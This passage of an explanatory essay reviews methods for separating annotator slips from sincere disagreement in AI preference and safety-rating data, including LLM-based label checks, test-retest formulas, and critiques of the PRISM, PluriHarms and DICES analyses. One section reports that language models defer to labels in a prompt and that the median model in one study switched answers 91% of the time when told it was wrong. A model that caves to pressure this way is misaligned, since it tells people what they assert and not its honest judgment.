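$$r_A - r_B \sim \mathcal{N}\bigl(\mu_A-\mu_B,\; \sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B\bigr)$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the two scores, which the researchers set higher during training for pairs that more raters called a tie. A large $\sigma$ means that people disagree about the response. This version scored 62% on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2, and a model that predicted how many raters would give each score from 1 to 5 reached 65% on HelpSteer2. These results are modest, but the first version was just as good as ordinary models at predicting which response raters preferred. A company could use such a model to identify pairs on which it shouldn't treat dissent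 as noise, but not to determine whether any one vote was careless.

### The label-in-a-haystack test

A different approach is to ask whether a reasonable person could give the label. Chochlakis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Humans Hallucinate Too*, call a label reasonable if someone who would have chosen differently can still accept a line of reasoning that leads to it. They test this with a language model, without needing explanations from the raters.

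The model receives instructions for a task, such as naming the emotions in a tweet, and a list of labeled examples. It then has to label the tweet used as the first example, so it could copy the recorded label from the prompt. If it gives a different label, the test flags the recorded one and offers the model's label as a replacement.

The test relies on language models' tendency to stick to their prior expectations. Seeing a label makes the model more likely to repeat it, even if it would otherwise have predicted a different one. The model should depart from the label only if it initially gave that label a very low probability, so the test should flag fewer minority views than directly comparing labels with the model's own predictions would.

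On tweets labeled with eleven emotions, the more capable models copied most of the recorded labels they were given but far fewer of the random ones. When they were given a random label, their answers were usually closer to the recorded label, which they hadn't been given, than to the random one. Smaller models tended to copy whichever label they were given.

The researchers also asked people whether the labels were reasonable:

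| Model and data | Copied labels that people found reasonable | Changed labels that people found reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, tweets | 25 of 30 | 4 of 30 |
| GPT-4o mini, tweets | 42 of 60 | 12 of 39 |
| GPT-4o mini, online comments | 28 of 37 | 6 of 23 |
| GPT-3.5, tweets | 23 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
| Llama 3 70B, tweets | 19 of 30 | 15 of 30 |

GPT-4 did well, since the human judges found only 13% of the labels it changed reasonable. For GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, the difference between the columns could be chance. The judges were six male student researchers aged 20 to 28, all colleagues of the researchers, so a label that made no sense to them might still make sense to others.

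The evidence that the corrections improve training is weak. When Chochlakis and colleagues replaced flagged labels throughout the tweet dataset, a classifier's F1 score rose from 68.9% to 69.2%. When they replaced labels only in the training data, the score fell to 68.0%. The gain appeared only when the test labels had changed too, which is the same problem that inflated Docta's results.

In the invented population, a model that applied this definition perfectly would copy all 150 minority ratings, because a reasonable person could call blunt drug advice safe or a crude joke unsafe. The estimated error rate would be zero, which is correct. But the model would also copy all 150 ratings in the population where they were slips, because a slip can produce a reasonable label. The test can catch absurd labels, such as "joy" for a message of condolence. It is much less useful when raters choose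 between "safe" and "unsafe" on contested items, because both labels are usually reasonable.

### Reasons invented afterwards

People can sincerely explain a choice with a reason that played no part in it. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested this by having 50 people each compare 20 pairs of responses from the HH-RLHF preference dataset. For four of the pairs, the next page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had selected and asked them to justify the choice.

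Participants did not notice 91% of the 200 swaps. One person had picked a reasonable answer about why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other answer, which says that Lucifer is a planet, they praised it as "specific and accurate".

A swap has the same effect as a misclick, because the recorded choice differs from the one the person meant to make. If these had been real misclicks, asking for a reason would have exposed only about 9% of them. The share may be higher in other settings. Wu's participants saw only one response while writing and had little cause to suspect a trick, whereas VariErr raters could see the whole item and reviewed their explanations later. Some of Wu's participants also missed the swap but described the response they had originally chosen, so a careful reader could have caught the mismatch. Still, a rater could invent a plausible reason for a misclick,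 and the error could then survive both rounds of VariErr, which would make its error count too low.

If a rater thinks of a reason only after choosing the label, a valid argument is still enough to show that the label is defensible. But the invented reason is misleading if a company wants to know whether the rater was paying attention.

Records of raters' behavior don't depend on what raters say about themselves. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how raters read the responses they were comparing. Raters who reread more tended to agree with others, while longer reading paths that looped back were more common when raters disagreed. But raters who read less of a response weren't more likely to disagree, so skipped text is not a reliable sign of a bad rating. These patterns are averages over many ratings, and a rater may loop back because they are confused or because the choice is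 hard.

### When a language model finds a view unfamiliar

Using language models to judge labels or explanations carries another risk. The haystack test flags labels that are very unlikely according to a model, but a label can be unlikely either because it is absurd or because the people who would give it are rare in the model's training data. Chochlakis and colleagues found that models accepted labels from different individual raters at similar rates, even when those raters often disagreed, which is some evidence against this concern. But on posts containing reclaimed slurs, the models did noticeably worse with labels that assumed the writer belonged to the group the slur targets, and the researchers urge "immense caution" in sensitive settings.

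More capable models won't necessarily solve this. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* found that reasoning learned from problems with checkable answers made models worse at predicting how raters would disagree. Such training may teach a model to look for one right answer where none exists. Asking models trained on human feedback to think step by step did help.

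Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) found in *From Fallback to Frontline* that language models can predict a group's average opinion better than human raters can, including raters from that group. One person's guess about what their group thinks varies a lot, while a model's estimate is more stable. A model that correctly predicts that 20% of people would call a response safe could keep a company from dismissing that view as an error.

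Models can also make the opposite error of accepting a bad label because it is in the prompt. GPT-4 did better on the haystack test than GPT-4o mini, and Chochlakis and colleagues suspect that newer models have learned to accept labels they would not have chosen. Wu found a similar weakness in 13 language models. When he told them that the response they had rejected was much better and asked them to reconsider, the median model switched to it 91% of the time.

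For these reasons, Chochlakis and colleagues advise against always accepting the model's replacement label. They suggest showing a flagged item to the same rater again later, so the rater can confirm or correct the original answer.

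## Asking the same rater again

Chochlakis and colleagues would show a rater only the flagged items a second time. If a company instead repeats a random sample of its questions, the share of answers that change estimates the error rate. This share measures test-retest consistency, which is how often a rater gives the same answer to a repeated question. The estimate needs no answer key because it compares each rater's answers only with that rater's earlier ones.

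### From changed answers to an error rate

Suppose a rater has a settled answer to a yes-or-no question but records the wrong one with probability $e$, independently each time. The two recorded answers differ when exactly one of them is wrong, so the share of answers that change is

$$d = 2e(1-e)$$

Solving for the error rate gives

$$e = \frac{1-\sqrt{1-2d}}{2}$$

If 18% of answers change, the error rate is 10%. The calculation assumes only that each rater has a settled answer, not that a response has one correct label.

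In the invented population, every rater is careful and sincere, so nobody's answer changes and the estimate is zero, which is correct. In the other population from the first section, everyone agrees and all the minority ratings are slips. The first round of ratings looks the same in both, but the second round doesn't:

| | Kind A answers that change | Kind B answers that change | Estimated error, kind A | Estimated error, kind B | Overall |
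|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is sincere | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minority ratings are slips | 32% | 18% | 20% | 10% | 15% |

Confident learning, Docta and Dawid-Skene give 15% for both populations. The company should apply the formula to each kind separately, because pooling different error rates makes the estimate slightly too low. Here 25% of all answers change, so the pooled estimate is 14.6%.

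If a rater's two answers differ, we can't tell which one was the mistake. With an error rate of 10%, a third answer would match the rater's real view 90% of the time. The formula also estimates the share of wrong labels, which is only half the rate of random clicking when the errors are random clicks.

*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on whether human feedback reflects real preferences, recommends repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items. In its example, five raters each label 2,000 items at 50 cents per label, so repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to the $5,000 budget.

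Fifteen to 20 repeats per rater seem too few to measure one person's consistency reliably, though that number has been described as enough. A rater with a true error rate of 10% would usually change between one and seven of 20 answers, which gives estimated error rates from 3% to 23%. Twenty repeats can identify someone who clicks at random, but they can't rank ordinary raters. Pooling the repeats from many raters can give a good estimate of the error rate for the whole dataset.

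### Where the estimate goes wrong

Memory makes the estimate too low. A rater who misread a response and remembers calling it safe will probably call it safe again. If raters with a 10% error rate repeat half their answers from memory, only 9% of answers change and the estimate falls to 4.7%. Ghafouri and colleagues advise putting at least 20 other items between repeats and using a different session where possible. They suggest waiting one to two weeks in the most thorough studies.

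In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. After a long delay, they scored some of the pairs again, in reverse order as a further precaution. Depending on the question, they gave exactly the same score in 16 to 19 of 24 cases.

A long delay also gives people time to change their minds. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 of the people who had scored chatbot responses for PRISM two years earlier. When shown the description of ideal AI behavior they had written in 2023, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. This is weak evidence of stable views, because people may readily endorse their own words, and 47% chose to edit the text.

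Judgments of particular conversations were less stable, even within one sitting. The same people talked to four chatbots, then scored and ranked them. The chatbot with the highest score was also ranked first 68.8% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Few people change their outlook within minutes, so many mismatches probably come from close calls, tied scores or slips.

Close calls make the estimate too high. In the hypothetical company's preference data, three people in ten see no difference between the two responses and pick at random. If asked again, they would change half of their answers, or 15% of all answers, and the formula would give an error rate of 8% even though nobody made a mistake. A "no difference" button would bring that estimate down to zero. Ghafouri and colleagues also discuss a person who would choose the same response 75% of the time. They consider this a weak preference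 that can still be worth training on, but the formula would give an error rate of 25%.

Repeat ratings don't reveal errors that a rater makes every time. The DICES raters who judged the user's words along with the chatbot's would presumably do so again. Ghafouri and colleagues make the same point about a rater who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and consistently applies that reading. The formula can also give a low error rate when the true rate is very high. A rater who misses the sarcasm in a remark 90% of the time changes their answer 18% of the time, as does a rater who misses it 10% of the time.

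A worker who clicks "safe" on everything without reading and a tolerant rater who sincerely gives the same answers are both perfectly consistent. The company can distinguish them by swapping the positions of the two buttons for the second round. A worker who always clicks the left button will then contradict every earlier answer, while the tolerant rater will still choose "safe". Reversing the order of the two responses does the same for preference pairs. Swapping the buttons fails if the careless worker looks for the word "safe" and clicks that.

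### Repeated ratings in PRISM

Training on human feedback assumes that people have preferences about a model's responses and that the rating task captures them. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt both assumptions, citing Philip Converse's 1964 finding that people asked the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Survey researchers call an answer with no opinion behind it a non-attitude.

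PRISM wasn't designed to test consistency, but some of its raters happened to score the same thing more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of near-identical items scored by the same person. In 136 of them (19.9%), the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. They then kept only the pairs in which the prompt, the response and the model were all identical, which left 44 cases, and sorted these into four categories:

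| Category | Supposed cause | Cases | Average difference | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no real preference | 25 | 36.5 points | A standard reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a view on the spot, and different considerations stand out each time | 14 | 33.1 points | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
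| Measurement artifact | The rater is confused or not reading | 4 | 31.0 points | A reply that only repeated the user's question scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | The rater cares but hasn't made up their mind | 1 | 22.0 points | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

These examples show that one person can give the same text very different scores, but not how often this happens, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected the 44 cases for their large differences and don't report how many identical items received similar scores. They acknowledge this limitation.

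The categories are also judgments about the content, since nobody asked the raters what they were thinking. A case counts as a non-attitude mainly when the researchers can't imagine a reasonable preference about the exchange. All 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, were classified as non-attitudes. This pattern largely follows from how Ghafouri and colleagues defined the categories, although they treat it as evidence that the categories are meaningful. A rater whose hand slipped on the slider would produce the same numbers as one with no opinion.

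Another possible explanation is that PRISM's scores depended on which responses appeared together. Kirk and colleagues report that raters saw up to four models' responses to their opening prompt and scored each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The conversation continued with the highest-scoring model, which gave two responses at every later turn. A rater might therefore score the same plain greeting higher beside a broken reply than beside a friendlier one.

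Some of the repeated ratings may have appeared on the same screen. Ghafouri and colleagues describe the ratings as coming from different occasions, but none of their filters requires the two scores to come from different turns. In one case, the model just echoed a remark about someone being "confused and befuddled", and the rater scored the echo 91 and 50. Few people would type that remark in two separate conversations, but a model could easily produce the same echo twice in one turn. Four of the nine published PRISM examples include a score of exactly 50, which could come from a slider that the rater left near the middle. Differences like these would still indicate poor data, but not that a preference had changed over time.

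### Is the PRISM rate 20% or 55%?

An appendix to the same paper gives a much higher rate of 54.9% (24,138 inconsistent pairs out of 43,933) at the same similarity threshold. This set of pairs is 64 times as large as the one behind the 19.9%, so the two figures can't describe the same comparison.

The larger set probably includes different responses to the same prompt. PRISM has about 8,000 conversations, and the four opening responses in each form six pairs, for a total of roughly 48,000. A rater who gives one response 90 and another 40 isn't being inconsistent if the first response is better.

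The rate in the appendix stays between 54% and 55% whether the prompts are loosely related or identical. This also suggests that the rate doesn't measure instability, which should fall as the items become more alike.

The same problem seems to affect the main text's claim that the typical PRISM rater gave conflicting scores on more than half of the similar pairs they rated. The median behind this claim, 56.4%, is close to the appendix's rate and far from 19.9%. The 19.9% figure is the better estimate of how often raters contradicted themselves, although even it includes some pairs of responses that weren't identical.

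### Reworded prompts in PluriHarms

PluriHarms has no repeated items, because each rater scored each prompt once. Ghafouri and colleagues instead looked for prompts with similar meanings and found seven pairs. They judged three pairs to be equivalent requests in different words. Across these, 16.7% of the comparisons differed by more than 30 points:

| Pair | Average harm score, first version | Average harm score, second version | Raters whose scores differ by over 30 points |
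|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding security flaws in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

One rater scored the two reactor prompts 100 and 0. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that raters like this one respond to surface wording rather than to the request.

This depends on the pairs being equivalent, which is doubtful for two of them. On average, raters scored the first reactor prompt as 15 points more harmful than the second. The first mentions ignoring alarms, while the second mentions maximizing power output, which some readers may have taken for an engineering question. In the security pair, one version asks how a researcher finds weaknesses "without exploiting them". Under Ghafouri and colleagues' rules, a stated protective purpose makes a request less harmful, but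 they apply that rule to a pair about self-injury and not to this one.

The way the prompts were written is another reason for doubt. Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each starting prompt, from harmless to clearly harmful, and kept at most two. Two prompts with similar wording may well be versions of the same starting prompt, written to differ in harm.

The other four pairs are better evidence of error. In each, Ghafouri and colleagues judged one prompt to be more harmful, and raters reversed that order by more than 15 points in 7.9% of comparisons. One rater gave 100 to a request for a story about children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version. A slip or a misread scale seems more likely than a sincere opinion. But some reversals may be sincere. The highest rate, 11.2%, is for the self-injury pair, where one version adds that the user wants to avoid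 the risks, which a suspicious rater could see as an excuse.

Ghafouri and colleagues also surveyed 15 people using two reworded pairs. About 13% of participants, only two people, gave scores at least 15 points apart for equivalent content.

### Are inconsistent raters more lenient?

The paper's most striking claim is that raters with low inconsistency gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than raters with high inconsistency. If that were right, careless or uncertain raters would be making the harm scores too low, and removing those raters would raise the average.

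The measure behind this claim doesn't use repeated or reworded prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues had three language models sort the PluriHarms prompts into harm themes, such as child harm or privacy. For each rater and each theme with at least five prompts, they calculated

$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{average variance of random sets of the rater's scores}}$$

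Each random set has as many prompts as the theme. A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores vary as much within the theme as across unrelated prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as weak or missing preferences.

But prompts on one theme can differ greatly in harm. A question about keeping children safe online and a request for help harming them both concern child harm, but a careful rater should score them very differently. A rater who gives every prompt on the theme the same high score without reading further would have a ratio of zero.

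The ratio can also depend on strictness alone. Suppose ten prompts are ranked from 1 to 10 by harm, and the five worst form a theme. Two raters each apply a fixed rule and never make a mistake:

| | Rule | Scores in the theme | Average score, all ten prompts | Inconsistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rater | 100 from level 6 up, otherwise 0 | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Lenient rater | 100 from level 9 up, otherwise 0 | 0, 0, 0, 100, 100 | 20 | about 1.7 |

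The lenient rater looks inconsistent only because their cutoff falls inside the theme. Dividing by the rater's variance doesn't correct for this. A rater who scores almost everything near the top, with a few low scores for harmless prompts, will have low ratios in every theme that contains none of those harmless prompts. The effect would reverse for a theme made up of mild prompts, so its size depends on which themes the analysis includes. The effect could produce the reported correlation of −0.65 between the ratio and the average harm score even if no rater contradicted themselves. Removing raters with high ratios could then remove sincere, lenient people.

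Two of the headline figures also seem too high. According to the abstract, filtering out inconsistent raters shifts the average score by over 13 points, but 13.2 points is the difference between the average scores of the more and less consistent halves of the raters. Dropping the less consistent half would move the overall average by only about half that, or 6.6 points.

The abstract also reports that removing the inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. In the appendix, using only the more consistent raters flips the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and using only the *less* consistent raters flips it on 11. These total 28 prompts, or 18.7%, so the published figure appears to add the results of two opposite filters.

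Even the 17 flips aren't all due to consistency. Each verdict comes from repeated samples of five raters, and a prompt counts as harmful if most of them score it above 50. Li and colleagues deliberately chose borderline prompts, and 64% are at the three middle levels of intended harm, so small changes in the rater pool can flip a verdict. Removing a random half of the raters would show how many flips to expect by chance, but Ghafouri and colleagues don't report that comparison.

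### Checking how raters behave

Many projects identify careless raters by their behavior. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the 123 DICES raters this way. The median time to read a conversation and answer its questions was 120 seconds. For each rater, they calculated the share of conversations that took less than a half, a third and a quarter of that time, since many very fast answers suggest inattention. They chose the 19 by hand, based on these shares and on how uniform each rater's labels were. They also removed 13 of the 173 raters in a larger DICES set.

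Response time gives evidence about whether a rater was careful that the ratings alone don't. Nobody can read a long conversation and answer 16 safety questions about it in a few seconds. But moderately fast responses are harder to interpret, because a person who sees no harm can answer "No" throughout, while someone who objects has to work out which kinds of harm apply. A sincere, tolerant rater might therefore answer faster and more uniformly than the others.

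Aroyo and colleagues removed 5 of their 62 female raters (8%) and 14 of their 61 male raters (23%). Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. The men may have been less careful, or more of them may have had a lenient view that looked like carelessness.

The second possibility matters for later research. In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) used the remaining 104 raters to study which groups have distinctive views on safety. They found that White men agreed with one another unusually often and chose "safe" over "unsafe" by nearly three to one. Only nine of the 104 were White men, so removing or keeping a few could change that result. Both teams write that separating sincere disagreement from noise needs more work. The DICES release includes the flagged raters' answers, so anyone can repeat an analysis with and without them.

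Attention checks are another common tool. A check needs a question with a known answer, and for subjective tasks researchers often use one on which earlier raters agreed. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) used four such questions for one of its tasks. On each, 13 or 14 of 15 earlier raters had given the same label. Each new rater saw two of the four.

Such a check covers only clear cases, so passing it is weak evidence that a rater is careful on contested ones. Failing it doesn't prove carelessness either. If the one or two dissenters in 15 were sincere, a company that excluded everyone who missed either question would lose 13% to 25% of its careful raters. Experts' labels would be even worse as test answers for DICES, because they differ from the raters' majority on 34% of conversations.

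*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* avoids this problem by including pairs of identical responses, whose similarity isn't a matter of opinion. A company could do the same with preference pairs by showing two identical responses and offering a "no difference" button. This catches raters who aren't reading, without penalizing anyone for their values, but it can't detect raters who have misunderstood a guideline.

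### When raters learn on the job

Raters may also change their answers because they have improved at the task. Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026), in *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, studied this with 25 raters, including psychologists, communication experts, teachers, parents and adolescents. The raters looked for 20 social influence techniques, such as flattery, in written dialogues. Each labeled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others over two weeks, and finally the first 30 again.

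On average, the raters kept only 65% of their original technique labels. Agreement between a rater's first and second answers, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.44 overall, 0.51 for the experts and 0.39 for the others. Agreement between different raters was lower, at about 0.32 in both rounds.

Much of the change was in one direction. Raters used the label "liking" 25% less often in the second round and the more specific "labeling" 46% more often, and the most common substitution was from "liking" to "labeling". Independent slips with a constant error rate would produce about as many switches in one direction as in the other. For example, switching from "safe" to "unsafe" and switching from "unsafe" to "safe" would both have probability $e(1-e)$. A company that sees many more switches in one direction can conclude that its raters' standards have changed, and it shouldn't use the formula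 to estimate slips.

Markiewicz and colleagues suggest that the raters had become more competent. The raters felt more confident and spent 5.9 minutes on each dialogue instead of 6.6. A language model given 30 examples also did slightly better with labels from the second round, scoring 0.536 instead of 0.521 on a measure of overlap with the techniques the majority had labeled in the other dialogues. But between the first round and the rest of the work, the researchers held a session to answer questions and clear up misunderstandings. The second-round labels may match the majority's labels better simply because the raters made both after that session.

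Fatigue could also explain part of the change. The raters reported more effort and frustration at the end and rated their own performance lower. Markiewicz and colleagues interpret this as a normal stage of learning, in which people become more aware of their mistakes. But tired people would also work faster and feel they were doing worse.

Asking a third time would help distinguish these explanations. If raters make independent slips at a constant rate, each of the three answers is equally likely to be the odd one out. If they learn early and then settle, the odd one out will usually be the first answer, and if they tire near the end, it will more often be the last.
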